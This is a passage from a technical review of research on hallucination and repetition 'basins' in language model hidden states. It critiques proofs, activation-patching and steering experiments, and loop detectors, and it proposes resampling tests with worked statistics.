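where A and F limit how much the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer can magnify the difference between two states, and N does the same for normalisation, which rescales a vector. The proof assumes that N is below 1 and concludes that a small enough ball and even enough attention will bring α below 1 as well. That doesn't follow. If N = 0.9 and A and F are both 0.2, α is 1.26 and the bound allows distances to grow. Shrinking the ball need not help, because A and F can be just as large close to the centre. The proof also has each layer normalise the sum of the old state and the update, whereas the Llama and Qwen models in the experiments normalise the input to each update and leave the sum alone.

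A separate lemma, that true answers mostly stay out of the ball, is false. Under the lemma, if the average distance of true answers from the centre is at least ρ, at most a fraction r/ρ of them are within r of it. Suppose that 90 of 100 true answers are at distance 0.5 and the other ten are at distance 100. The average distance is 10.45, so fewer than 10% of the answers should be within distance 1, but 90% are. The proof relies on Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is large, but the lemma requires a limit on how often it is small.

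Even with a sound proof of contraction, the theorem would cover only one pass through the layers. The next token starts again at the first layer with its own vector. Attention can pass information to it from the trapped token, but the theorem doesn't imply that the next token is trapped too.

### Where true and false answers overlap

The experiments measure how well hidden states separate true answers from false ones, which is simpler than measuring trapping. Cherukuri and Varshney average the hidden states of known true answers and of known false ones, then classify a new answer by its distance from the two averages. The table shows the score at each model's best layer. The score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen false answer as more false than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

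| Task | Four models with 1 to 3 billion weights | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | 0.91–1.00 | – | – |
| Factual questions (HaluEval) | 0.73–0.99 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.61–0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Claims to verify (FEVER) | 0.52–0.73 | – | – |
| Summaries (HaluEval) | 0.51–0.68 | – | – |

In the small models, true and false answers separate well for factual questions but overlap for summaries. Cherukuri and Varshney explain that a factual question has one right answer, so a model that lacks it can only end up in the uninformative state, while a summary can be right or wrong in many ways. They expect a misconception to look like a true memory because the model recalls it confidently. They conclude that basins depend on the task.

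The two larger models show the reverse pattern, with poor separation on factual questions and excellent separation on misconceptions. According to the paper's discussion, scores for misconceptions stay near chance in all models, but its results contradict this. These two models had only 1,000 examples per task, but a score of 0.94 is still far from chance.

The theory behind the task pattern also suggests the opposite of what was measured. The paper proves a lower limit on the spread of true answers divided by the spread of false ones, and this limit rises with the number of valid answers. Summaries, which have the most valid answers, should therefore have the highest limit. In Llama-3.2-1B, the measured ratio was 4.55 and 10.00 on the two sets of factual questions and 1.45 on summaries. Ratios above a lower limit don't refute it, but this limit gives no reason to expect a lower ratio on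 summaries than on factual questions.

The paper nearly always says that a basin exists when the score is above about 0.7. Such a score shows that two groups of vectors have different averages, as do the vectors for French and English text. Some scores are suspiciously high. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.2-1B separated the groups perfectly at layer 1, before it could have done much to work out whether a multi-step answer was true. The prompt templates place an answer after each question, and the labels come from the datasets, so the model may have been reading ready-made false answers that differed from the true ones in length or style.

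For misconceptions, Cherukuri and Varshney also divide the false answers into several basins by assigning each hidden state to the nearest of K centres. Their theorem that these basins cover the whole set holds for any collection of points and any K centres. The same method would also divide the true answers into K regions.

They come closest to testing for a trap when they measure how often a state that has entered the ball leaves it again, using Llama-3.2-1B on the HaluEval questions. To interpret that rate, we would need the same measurement for a ball of equal size around the true answers.

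### Moving states toward the centre

Cherukuri and Varshney also change hidden states while the model writes. To reduce hallucination, they add a multiple of the difference between the two averages:

h′ = h + λ (μ_true − μ_false)

The strength λ depends on how close the state is to the basin and how fast it is approaching, and ranges from 0 to 0.5 in their tests. They report that this lowers the probability of hallucination, and that pushing states the other way raises it more than pushing them in a random or perpendicular direction.

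That probability comes from a classifier trained on hidden states, not from a check of what the model wrote. If the classifier has learned that states near μ_false tend to be false, moving a state toward μ_false will raise its estimate even if the answer stays the same. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the line between the averages, so both controls should move the classifier's estimate less. The pushes during generation also used only five prompts. Having GPT-4 judge the steered texts, using the prompt in the paper's appendix, would have been a more direct test.

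### One prompt, two outcomes

Akarlar asks whether a run that starts to go wrong can still be corrected, and compares runs from the same prompt. Because the runs share a prompt, differences in question difficulty can't explain why some answers are false.

The 61 prompts included 14 about facts, 14 with a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,") and 22 about invented people, places and theories. The remaining 11 covered misconceptions, multi-step questions and arithmetic. Qwen2.5-1.5B continued each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, and a program searched each continuation for words that marked it as correct or false. Many continuations contained neither kind of word, including 17 of the 20 for the prompt about the 23rd US president.

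On 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false continuations in 20 runs, so none of these prompts exceeds a threshold of 0.9 for false answers. They include 13 of the 14 false premises but only 8 of the 22 invented subjects. Another 13 prompts exceed the threshold, with false text in 19 or 20 runs, and 12 of them concern invented subjects, such as a "Treaty of Borgovia". A model trained to continue text will naturally continue a sentence about an invented treaty by making up details.

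To find when correct and false runs separate, Akarlar compared the average next-token distributions of the two groups, P and Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

Before the first token, both groups have the same input, so their distributions are identical and the divergence is zero. One token later, the divergence ranges from 0.12 to 19.25 across prompts and exceeds the chosen threshold of 0.5 in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar describes this as an immediate commitment to a correct or false trajectory.

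The jump is largely automatic, because a run that has begun to write "Yangon" has a different input from one that has begun to write "Naypyidaw", so the model predicts different next tokens. The jump doesn't show that the first run can no longer correct itself. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the fork and not its mechanism. In the paper's Amazon example, the correct and the false continuation both start with the word "it", and the correct one rejects the premise only after a pointless first sentence. The sample sizes are also inconsistent, since the averages by category cite 19 prompts about invented subjects but only eight of those had both outcomes.

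### The patching experiment

The main evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Akarlar used eight of the 27 prompts and proceeded as follows:

1. Save the hidden states of correct and false runs of the same prompt.
2. At one layer and one step, replace the newest token's hidden state in a correct run with that of a false run, or the other way round.
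3. Let the model continue from there, and classify the result.

With three trials per prompt, each combination of layer and direction had 24 trials. The table gives the results for patches made one token into the run.

| Condition | Correct runs that became false | False runs that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 28 layers | 87.5% | 33.3% |
| Average of 28 layers | 68.5% | 16.0% |
| New sample, no patch | not reported | 10.4% |
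| Correct state from a different prompt | not reported | 12.5% |
| State from another false run of the same prompt | not applicable | 12.5% |

Akarlar concludes that false answers form a stable basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave, while correct runs are only weakly stable.

A simpler explanation is possible, because the model answers these eight prompts correctly in only 10.4% of unpatched runs. Suppose a patch only makes the model draw a new continuation, and new continuations are false 65% of the time and correct 10% of the time. Then 65% of correct runs would become false and 10% of false runs would become correct. This ratio of 6.5 is larger than the experiment's average of 4.3, even without a basin. The paper compares its corruption rates with the 10.4% rate of correct answers, but the relevant baseline is the rate of false answers in unpatched runs.

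One part of the experiment accidentally provides such a baseline. Akarlar also kept the patch at layer 20 and varied the step from 0 to 4. Step 0 is the end of the prompt, where the paper confirms that correct and false runs have identical hidden states, so a patch there replaces a state with itself. Yet at every step, including step 0, between 58% and 67% of correct runs became false. If the experiment ran as described, a patch that changed nothing was about as damaging as the others, and most of the corruption effect is the default failure rate.

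The difference between layers may be noise as well. If all 28 layers had a true correction rate of 16%, the chance that at least one would reach 33.3% in 24 independent trials each would be about 55%. If they all had a true corruption rate of 68.5%, the chance that at least one would reach the observed peak of 87.5% would be about 58%. Repeated measurements of the same condition also suggest noise. Patching layer 20 at step 1 corrupted 87.5% of correct runs in one series and 58.3% in another. It corrected 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of false runs in three series.

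This instability weakens the evidence that leaving the basin takes a sustained push. In the series that tested this claim, a patch at one step corrected 12.5% of runs, and patches at four steps corrected 33.3%. But the same single patch corrected 29.2% of runs in another series, and compared with that rate, the gain would be one run in 24.

Correction at the best layer exceeds the baseline (p = 0.025), but that test does not account for choosing the best of 28 layers, and Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory. The average of 16.0% is slightly more than one standard error above the baseline of 10.4%. The eight prompts also seem unusual. Across all 27 prompts, 32% of the original samples were correct, nearly the same as the best correction rate. Even the eight prompts with the fewest correct samples averaged 16%, which is above the baseline, so Akarlar either used prompts on which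 the model was especially likely to fail or scored them differently.

### The control that would settle it

The paper's controls with random and mismatched states test only whether false runs become correct. To test whether the false state itself causes corruption, an experimenter could compare patching it into correct runs with three alternatives: patching in the state from another correct run of the same prompt at the same layer and step, patching in a state from an unrelated prompt, and restarting from the same token without a patch. If the false state causes clearly more false answers than all three, the corruption depends on something specific to that state. If all four conditions produce false answers at similar rates, correct runs on these prompts are fragile. Akarlar recommends at least 100 trials per condition, with the layers chosen in advance.

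A small test on a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, shows why such a comparison matters. Using the steering tool *BrainPatch*, its developer pushed the model's hidden state along a chosen feature. This changed the output, but a random push of the same size changed it more. This is one person's informal result, but it shows that a disturbed run can go wrong regardless of what the disturbance contains.

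*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) includes a control of this kind. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the key words with those of another question. This changed the model's internal signs of truthfulness far more often than replacing random words did. The experiment didn't examine the answers that followed, so it shows that such a control is practical but doesn't replace one that examines the answers.

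*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) tested correction on a larger model, LLaMA-2 13B. It patched single layers from correct runs into incorrect ones and measured how much of the correct token's logit came back. The average effect was about zero at every depth and for every category of question. Such patches would have little effect in a deep basin, but also in a model that spreads the relevant information over many layers. The paper says that researchers would need to patch several layers at once to tell whether the processing is spread out or has a specific location that the method missed.

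Akarlar reports one observation that fits the basin description better than the patching rates do. In preliminary experiments, a direction in the hidden states distinguished false from correct runs with about 80% accuracy. Removing this direction while the model wrote did not prevent false answers, and the signal reappeared within two or three steps. However, the earlier tokens were still in the text, so the model could have recomputed the signal from them. Repeating the test with the false words deleted would distinguish a basin from recomputation.

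### What the prompt already predicts

Before the model writes anything, its hidden state contains information about how often its continuations will be false. Akarlar trained a linear probe to predict this rate from the hidden state of each prompt's last token, testing it on each of 61 prompts after training on the other 60. At layer 15, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.776. None of 1,000 random reassignments of the rates to prompts produced a correlation as high.

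A relationship like this must exist with or without basins, because the prompt determines the probability of every continuation. The probe shows that part of it is easy to read, and seems to detect the type of prompt. The correlation was −0.05 within the prompts about invented subjects and −0.20 within those with false premises. Only the factual prompts showed a hint of a relationship, at 0.45, which could be due to chance.

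Using the counts in the paper's appendix, we can predict each prompt's hallucination rate without the hidden states, by taking the average rate of the other prompts in its category. These predictions have a correlation of 0.84 with the actual rates, higher than the probe's. The model makes things up about invented subjects 89% of the time and about real facts 23% of the time, so recognising an invented subject is enough for a good prediction.

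Akarlar also sorted the hidden states into five clusters. One contains 13 of the false-premise prompts, with an average false rate of 46%, and Akarlar calls it the "saddle" cluster because its prompts seem to lie on the boundary between basins. But these prompts may cluster because sentences that begin with a false premise are similar in form. A false rate near one half could mean that a prompt is close to a boundary, or just that the model is unsure. Paraphrasing the prompts would test for a boundary, because small changes to a prompt near one should move the false rate sharply up or down.

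The prompt's hidden state also helps predict hallucination in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Persona-Vector Routing* scores the risk from the prompt's last token and steers the model only when the risk is high. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 38.6% to 51.2%. This doesn't establish that hallucination is a basin, because the risk score would be equally useful if some questions were merely harder for the model than others.

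### Facts as basins

In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) instead describe each learned fact as a basin and say that a model hallucinates when it has no basin for what it was asked. A state that Cherukuri and Varshney would place deep in the hallucination basin would be outside every basin for Liang and colleagues.

The researchers taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 1,600 invented facts, each linking a label such as E000000 to a five-digit code. The training changed only small sets of added weights, so they could choose which parts of the network stored the facts. When every training example used the same wording, the model recalled the codes perfectly in that wording and almost never in any other. When training used 53 wordings and the added weights included some in the feed-forward networks, the model recalled the codes perfectly however the question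 was phrased.

Many different starting texts lead to the same answer, which is better evidence for something like a basin than a difference between averages. The result also shows how a basin around a correct fact can cause errors. After the training with 53 wordings, the model no longer read codes from the prompt. If the prompt gave a code that differed from the learned one, the model began with the learned code's first digit about 77% of the time, but its accuracy fell to near chance by the fifth digit while its confidence stayed the same.

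The account of hallucination as the absence of a basin fits the data less well. Before the training, the model correctly declined to give codes for unknown labels. Afterwards, it confidently invented them, probably in part because the training included no refusals. If the account is right, the hidden states for unknown labels should wander. Liang and colleagues tested 60 such queries and found that the states wandered in 29, while in the other 31 they settled into the basin of a code that belonged to another label. The model was also more confident in the runs that settled.

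However, capture didn't determine which code the model wrote. About a third of the invented codes matched learned ones, 17 to 21 times the rate expected by chance. Only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the label whose hidden state was nearest. Liang and colleagues attribute the rest to a bias in the final step that turns hidden states into tokens.

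## Finding error basins from text and activations

When Liang and colleagues tested a model on unknown labels, the stored fact that a hidden state had settled near was a poor predictor of the code the model then wrote. Any sign of an error basin needs a similar check against the model's actual runs. The signs also require different levels of access. Anyone can search a finished text for repetition, but measuring entropy requires the model's output probabilities, and reading hidden states requires the model itself. Only rerunning the model from a given state measures capture probability directly, and this takes the most compute.

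### Signals in the text

The simplest detector counts repeated sequences. Pipis and colleagues counted text as a loop if the same 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. This rule rarely flags sound prose, but it detects loops late. A 25-token cycle has to run for about 500 tokens before the rule applies. The rule also misses loops in which one word changes every cycle, as the year did in the text about Fast Eddie.

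The share of distinct tokens is the number of different tokens divided by the total, and changing one word makes little difference to it. If a model writes "the word is the pair sorted" 40 times, and we count words as tokens, the text has 240 tokens but only five different ones, a share of 0.02. Xu, Wu and colleagues treat a share of 0.2 or less as a sign of collapse. They compute it over the latest 256 tokens while the model is writing, because the share falls in any long text as common words recur. The measure ignores word order, so a correct table that fills 400 cells with the same 40 words would also look like a loop.

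Compressibility does depend on order. A compression program replaces a repeated string with a short reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. A standard program can reduce the 40 copies from about 1,160 characters to roughly 50, a ratio of 0.04. Xu, Wu and colleagues set their threshold at 0.12. They count a finished run as a loop only if it falls below both thresholds and comes within 20 tokens of the limit.

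All three measures miss repetition when the wording changes. These sentences make the same point three times: "Each word is a sorted pair. So every pair is written in order. The letters in a word are alphabetical." But 15 of their 20 words are distinct, and no phrase recurs. The measures also wrongly flag correct repetition, such as the decimals of 1/7.

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, compare passages by meaning. They split a chain of thought at its blank lines and use a small language model to turn each chunk into a vector. A chunk counts as "word salad" if its similarity to an earlier chunk is at least 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. This method still catches repeats with a changed number or word, but the threshold is so strict that it will miss most paraphrases. A short chunk such as "Let me check that" can also be flagged when it recurs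 in sound reasoning.

The study also measured how much of the text was word salad before and after a "chopping point", the first place where several flagged chunks occur in a row. The table shows the share of chunks flagged after that point for two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | 1.5B, greedy | 7B, greedy | 1.5B, T = 0.6 | 7B, T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 98% | 98% | 97% | 77% |
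| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 95% | 90% | 51% | 22% |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 99% | 82% | 60% | 14% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 97% | 96% | 94% | 43% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that a model is unlikely to get out of word salad on its own, and the results with greedy decoding support this. But at a temperature of 0.6, most of the larger model's text after the chopping point on the two harder mathematics tests was not word salad. Many of those runs must have stopped repeating themselves, unless they kept doing it in new words. The percentages are also of chunks rather than runs, so 14% could come from a few runs that stayed trapped while many others recovered.

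### Signals in the output probabilities

The entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of its spread, is

H = −Σᵢ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Entropy is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Duan and colleagues found that entropy drops toward zero when a loop begins. The drop stands out because entropy keeps fluctuating in runs without a loop.

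Measuring entropy requires no comparison with earlier text, but low entropy isn't specific to loops. Entropy is just as low when a model recites the alphabet or closes the brackets in a piece of code. Xu, Wu and colleagues had the same problem with a related signal, six tokens in a row whose top probability exceeds 0.9, which they used to trigger a program that intervenes in the run. With this signal alone, 21% of the interventions came too early and 35% of the runs still looped.

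The full detector from Xu, Wu and colleagues requires two of three signs (few distinct tokens, high compressibility and a confidence streak) and also checks that the repetition has lasted. It reduced early interventions to 1.7% and loops to 1.3%. Every prompt in this comparison led to a loop without intervention, so the test doesn't measure how often the detector would interrupt a run that wouldn't have looped. They acknowledge that the detector can miss repetition when the wording varies.

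### The dimension of a trace

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, use the entire next-token distribution. For each position t in a text, they list the logarithm of the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which gives one long vector xₜ. They then compute S(ε), the share of all pairs of these vectors that lie within a distance ε of each other. The correlation dimension d describes how fast this share shrinks as ε becomes small:

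S(ε) ∝ εᵈ

If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the distance ε doubles the number of pairs closer than ε, so d is 1. On a flat sheet, it quadruples the number, so d is 2. In general, doubling ε multiplies the number of pairs by 2ᵈ.

| Text or process | Typical d | Effect of doubling ε on the number of close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text with its words shuffled | above 10 | more than 1,000 times as many |
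| Encyclopedia articles on philosophy | about 6.5 | about 90 times |
| Program code | about 5 | 32 times |
| Pólya urn | below 2 | less than 4 times |

A Pólya urn is a simple model of self-reinforcement. Whenever someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time.

In an exact loop, d is 0. Once a 25-token cycle has settled, the same 25 vectors repeat, so about one pair in 25 is at distance zero, and S(ε) stays near 1/25 however small we make ε. Measuring d therefore gives a precise meaning to the description of degeneration as a collapse onto a smaller set of states.

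The dimension d also depends on how much text the model sees. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii limited three small models to very short contexts, d was about 3. It rose to about 8 with 32 tokens of context and fell to about 6.5 with long contexts. Any statement about the dimension of a text therefore has to specify the memory rule, as does any statement about a basin.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii report that the measure detects several forms of degeneration. It is less suitable as an early warning because it needs a long stretch of text. A thousand tokens give about 500,000 pairs. If d is 6.5, each halving of ε keeps about one in 90 of the close pairs, so we would expect fewer than one to remain after three halvings. A low dimension can also come from correct repetition rather than a failure.

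Vera Zúñiga considers this the closest published measurement to the two-token census, but the dimension describes the path of one text, while the census estimates how many starting points lead to a self-repeating token. A path can be very simple even if hardly any starting points lead to it, so the dimension gives information about a possible attractor but little about its basin.

### Recognising a loop from hidden states

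Loops are very easy to recognise from a model's hidden states. Duan and colleagues trained classifiers to separate looping from normal states in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. They used the average hidden state of each sentence for loops of sentences, and the hidden state of each token for loops of digits. Accuracy ranged from 99.1% to 99.8%. A linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and checks its sign, did about as well as more flexible ones.

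This result is less impressive than it sounds because the hidden states in a loop are nearly identical from cycle to cycle, so the looping examples form tight groups. If sentences from one trace end up in both the training and the test data, the classifier may be tested on near-copies of its training examples. A program that searches for repeated strings could also identify these states without access to the model.

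The classification task in *Word Salad Chopper* is harder because the classifier must work on new questions while the model is still writing. It uses the final-layer hidden state only at the blank line after each chunk. To train it, Xie and colleagues collected 1,000 traces per model and labelled every chunk after the chopping point as word salad, whether or not it repeated anything. For the 7B model, accuracy was 90% to 94% with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.6, it ranged from 94% on the science questions to 78% on the 2025 AIME.

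The weak result on the AIME is unsurprising, because only 14% of the 7B model's chunks after the chopping point there met the original definition. Many of the chunks labelled as word salad were therefore ordinary reasoning. The labels also never switch back, so a classifier can gain accuracy just by detecting that a chunk comes late in a trace.

The evidence supports the claim that the hidden states contain information about repetition, but not Xie and colleagues' stronger claim that the models are "self-aware" when trapped. A model has to represent what it has just written in order to continue it, so its hidden states will contain some information about repetition whether or not the model can use it to stop.

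When the classifier flags two chunks in a row, the system cuts the text there, adds a prompt to finish the answer, and limits how many more tokens the model can generate. With greedy decoding, this shortened the 1.5B model's output on the science questions by 57%, while accuracy fell from 32.8% to 31.8%. For the 7B model at a temperature of 0.6, the reduction ranged from 3% to 20%.

The results for the cut alone show how often an alarm is wrong. At a temperature of 0.6, the 7B model solved 89.8% of the school word problems. Simply cutting the text lowered accuracy to 78.2%, and letting the model finish returned it to 89.7%. In at least 11.5% of all runs, the classifier stopped a model that was not trapped and would have reached the right answer. On the science questions, the cut lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, so few of the runs it stopped there would have succeeded.

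### Forecasting a loop

A useful warning has to come before the text repeats. One candidate is semantic circularity, the return to the same ideas in different words. Duan and colleagues also drew it as a reasoning graph, in which each of 200 sentence clusters is a node and an arrow leads from each sentence's cluster to the next sentence's cluster. A trace that is going in circles keeps following the same few arrows.

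The warning sign is a fixed order of visits to nodes. A single return to an earlier node is not enough, because there are only 200 nodes and any trace of more than 200 sentences must revisit one. The clustering uses the whole trace, including sentences written after the loop began, so the graph can show when the loop started but cannot be used to detect it during the run.

For live forecasts, Duan and colleagues went back to the linear classifier. It gives each new sentence i a score xᵢ, which is positive if the hidden state resembles those found in loops. A single high score may be an accident, so they add up the scores with the cumulative-sum method, a standard way to detect a lasting change in a noisy series:

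Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

The reference value r is the average score in sound runs. Scores above r raise the sum S, and scores below r lower it. S never falls below zero, so a long sound passage cannot hide a later change. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row. In this example, r = 0.2, h = 1 and p = 3.

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Sum S | Sentences in a row above 1 |
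|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3 |

The alarm sounds at the sixth sentence. With p = 1 it would have sounded at the fourth.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on eight models, with at least 50 looping and 50 sound runs for each, all under greedy decoding. It gave a warning before the loop began in 64% to 76% of the looping runs and a false alarm in 24% to 34% of the sound ones. On average, the warning came about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, or 37 to 51 sentences, before the loop. Without the requirement that S stay high, the method caught more loops (72% to 86%) but gave false alarms in 40% to 62% of sound runs.

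Any alarm before the onset counts as an early detection, however early it comes and whatever set it off, so some of the detections must be luck. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the detection rate was 76% and the false-alarm rate was 28%. If 28% of the looping runs would also have set off an alarm for reasons unrelated to the loop, the method detected about two thirds of the rest, since (0.76 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.67. Accidental alarms also make the average lead uncertain, because one that comes early in a trace adds a very long lead.

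The false-alarm rate is also higher than the described procedure should produce. Duan and colleagues set the threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest value of S in 50 held-out sound runs per model. A new sound run from the same source should exceed the highest of those 50 values only about once in 51 cases. A rate of 24% or more suggests that the test runs differed from the calibration runs, or that the threshold was lower than described.

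The choice of r may contribute to false alarms in long runs. If r equals the average score in sound runs, x − r averages zero there, and S behaves like a random walk that can't go below zero. Its typical value grows with the square root of the number of sentences, so it is about twice as high after 400 sentences as after 100. If r were halfway between the average scores of sound and looping runs, S would tend to fall back toward zero in sound runs, but it would respond more slowly to a real loop.

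### Most alarms are false when loops are rare

Half of the runs in the test looped, a much higher rate than in normal use. Suppose instead that 5% of runs loop and that the alarm works as it did for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Of 1,000 runs, 50 would loop, and the alarm would go off in 38 of them. It would also go off in 266 (28%) of the 950 runs that don't loop. Only 38 of the 304 alarms, or one in eight, would be correct.

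The same model's statement-loop rates in the study show how much this depends on the setting. The table is based on the assumption that the detection rate stays at 76% and the false alarm rate at 28%.

| Setting | Runs with a statement loop | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 73% |
| LoopBench, T = 0.6 | 37% | 62% |
| Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA), T = 0.6 | 6% | 15% |
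| LoopBench, T = 1.0 | 2% | 6% |

If 5% of runs loop, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 28% to 4%, with no loss of detection, for half the alarms to be correct. Whether the current rates are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Seven false alarms for each real one may be tolerable if an alarm only starts a low-compute search for repeated ideas. Ending the run at each alarm would stop more than a quarter of the runs that would not have looped, to catch a few loops.

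An alarm can correctly forecast a loop without locating a basin. It may go off at a passage from which 40% of runs end in loops. That warning would be useful, but the passage is far below a 90% threshold for a basin.

### Whether disturbances shrink

None of these signals shows whether a run would return to its degenerate pattern after a disturbance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, measured something close to this in a different kind of model, the continuous diffusion language model. It starts with random vectors for all positions in a text, refines them together over a fixed number of steps, and converts them to tokens only at the end. At each step, the model predicts the vectors of the finished text, and in models with self-conditioning this prediction becomes part of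 the input to the next step. The trajectory runs through refinement steps instead of tokens, so the state stays the same size.

The main model, ELF-B, wrote repetitive text. On average, 7.3% of the four-word sequences in a sample repeated earlier ones. Ninety percent of the samples exceeded 1.92%, compared with only 5% of a set of BBC news articles. Switching off the feedback reduced repetition to 0.09%, but it also lowered the grammar score from 80 to 52. A model trained without self-conditioning also produced almost no repetition, which supports the view that the feedback causes it.

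To find out how the feedback responds to small disturbances, Zhang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Stop a run partway through and hold the noisy text and the noise level fixed, so that only the fed-back prediction u can vary. The model then acts as a map g that turns u into a new prediction.
2. Push u slightly in a direction v, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compare the results. The response is approximately (g(u + εv) − g(u − εv)) / 2ε.
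3. Use the response as the next direction and repeat 30 times. This singles out the direction in which a disturbance survives longest.
4. Record the gain μ₁, the factor by which a disturbance in that direction grows or shrinks in one step. Then find the gain μ₂ of the next most persistent direction.

Disturbances die out when the gain is below 1. If μ₁ is 0.9 and μ₂ is 0.3, after five steps a disturbance keeps 59% of its component in the first direction and 0.2% of its component in the second, so nearly all of what remains lies along the first direction.

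Zhang and colleagues measured the leading gain at six stages, from 40% to 90% of the way through a run, and found it was below 1 at all of them. The ratio μ₁/μ₂ rose from 1.00 at the first stage to about 3 at the last two, while mean repetition in the intermediate texts rose from 3.2% to 11.7%. In a separate test, they froze runs at 85% and applied the map 200 times. The relative change per application fell from 0.116 to about 0.00009, so the prediction had almost stopped changing.

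This is the most direct evidence discussed here that a process heading for repetition damps small disturbances. But it applies to the frozen map. In a real run, the noisy text changes at every step and the process soon ends, so the researchers present their account as a local approximation.

The evidence is also weaker for a basin than for an attractor. The gain was already below 1 at the first stage, when there was little repetition, so damping is not specific to repetitive states. If the frozen map shrinks disturbances everywhere, it has only one end point and no boundary. The noisy text would then make a run repeat itself, wherever its feedback started. One check is to insert the feedback from a run with little repetition into the frozen map of a highly repetitive run and see whether the map still reaches the same end point. Measuring the gains in runs with little repetition would show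 whether the damping is related to the failure.

### Resampling from successive prefixes

In an ordinary language model, the direct test is still to restart the model from successive points of a trace and estimate q(s) at each. It takes no access to the model's internals, and two rounds of sampling keep the cost down:

1. Fix the model, the decoding rule, the memory rule and the test for degeneration before looking at any results. The test might require, for example, that the last 500 tokens contain no new step.
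2. Choose traces that recovered as well as traces that failed. Even from a state with q = 0.9, one run in ten gets out, and a collection of failures contains none of these.
3. Cut each trace at about 12 points and generate 30 continuations from each. The standard error of each estimate is then at most 0.09, which is enough to see roughly where q rises.
4. Add cuts where q changes most and generate 200 new continuations from each, which brings the standard error down to at most 0.035. Leave the first 30 out of these estimates, because chance helped to decide where to look.
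5. Report an interval for each estimate as well as the estimate itself.

With four cuts in the second round, this takes 1,160 runs per trace. Each continuation should get the same number of new tokens. If all runs instead stopped at the same total length, those from later cuts would have fewer new tokens in which to escape, and q would rise along the trace for that reason alone.

The table uses invented counts to show what the second round might produce. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, which remain reliable when a proportion is close to 0 or 1.

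| Position of the cut | Degenerate continuations | Estimate of q | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tokens before loop onset | 38 of 200 | 0.19 | 0.14–0.25 |
| 1,000 tokens before | 104 of 200 | 0.52 | 0.45–0.59 |
| 500 tokens before | 184 of 200 | 0.92 | 0.87–0.95 |
| At loop onset | 194 of 200 | 0.97 | 0.94–0.99 |

The boundary at q = 1/2 lies close to the second cut. With a threshold of 0.9, the run is clearly inside the error basin at the onset, but the third cut is undecided because its interval includes values below 0.9. If the estimate stayed at 0.92, it would take about 870 continuations to raise the interval's lower limit above the threshold. Even if all of 20 continuations fail, the interval still extends down to 0.84, and it takes 35 failures out of 35 to put the lower limit above 0.9.

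The procedure can't find a basin's boundary in purely greedy runs. Continuing a greedy trace from any prefix reproduces that trace, apart from hardware differences, so every prefix of a looping trace, including the prompt, leads to the same loop. An experimenter has to change the text to find a boundary under greedy decoding.

Sampling many continuations from one trace also reveals little about other traces. If a study takes 200 continuations from each of five prompts, it has precise estimates for those prompts, but its sample size for any general claim about the model is five. Taking 20 continuations from each of 50 prompts would be more informative for such a claim and would require the same total number of continuations.

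Resampling could also improve the detectors that need less compute. Duan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues trained their classifiers on labels that record whether a passage repeats or comes after a repetition began. If researchers instead estimated the capture probability q for 500 prefixes, with 20 continuations each, they could train a classifier to predict q directly. Each estimate would be rough, with a standard error of up to 0.11, but the errors would largely average out over the training set. Testing this classifier on unseen prompts would show whether hidden states contain information about whether a run will be captured beyond what the text reveals.

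## What it takes to leave a basin

Capture probability describes undisturbed runs, while the depth of a basin is the smallest disturbance after which at least half of the runs leave and stay out. Every remedy for looping disturbs the run, the model or the decoding rule, so its results are evidence about depth.

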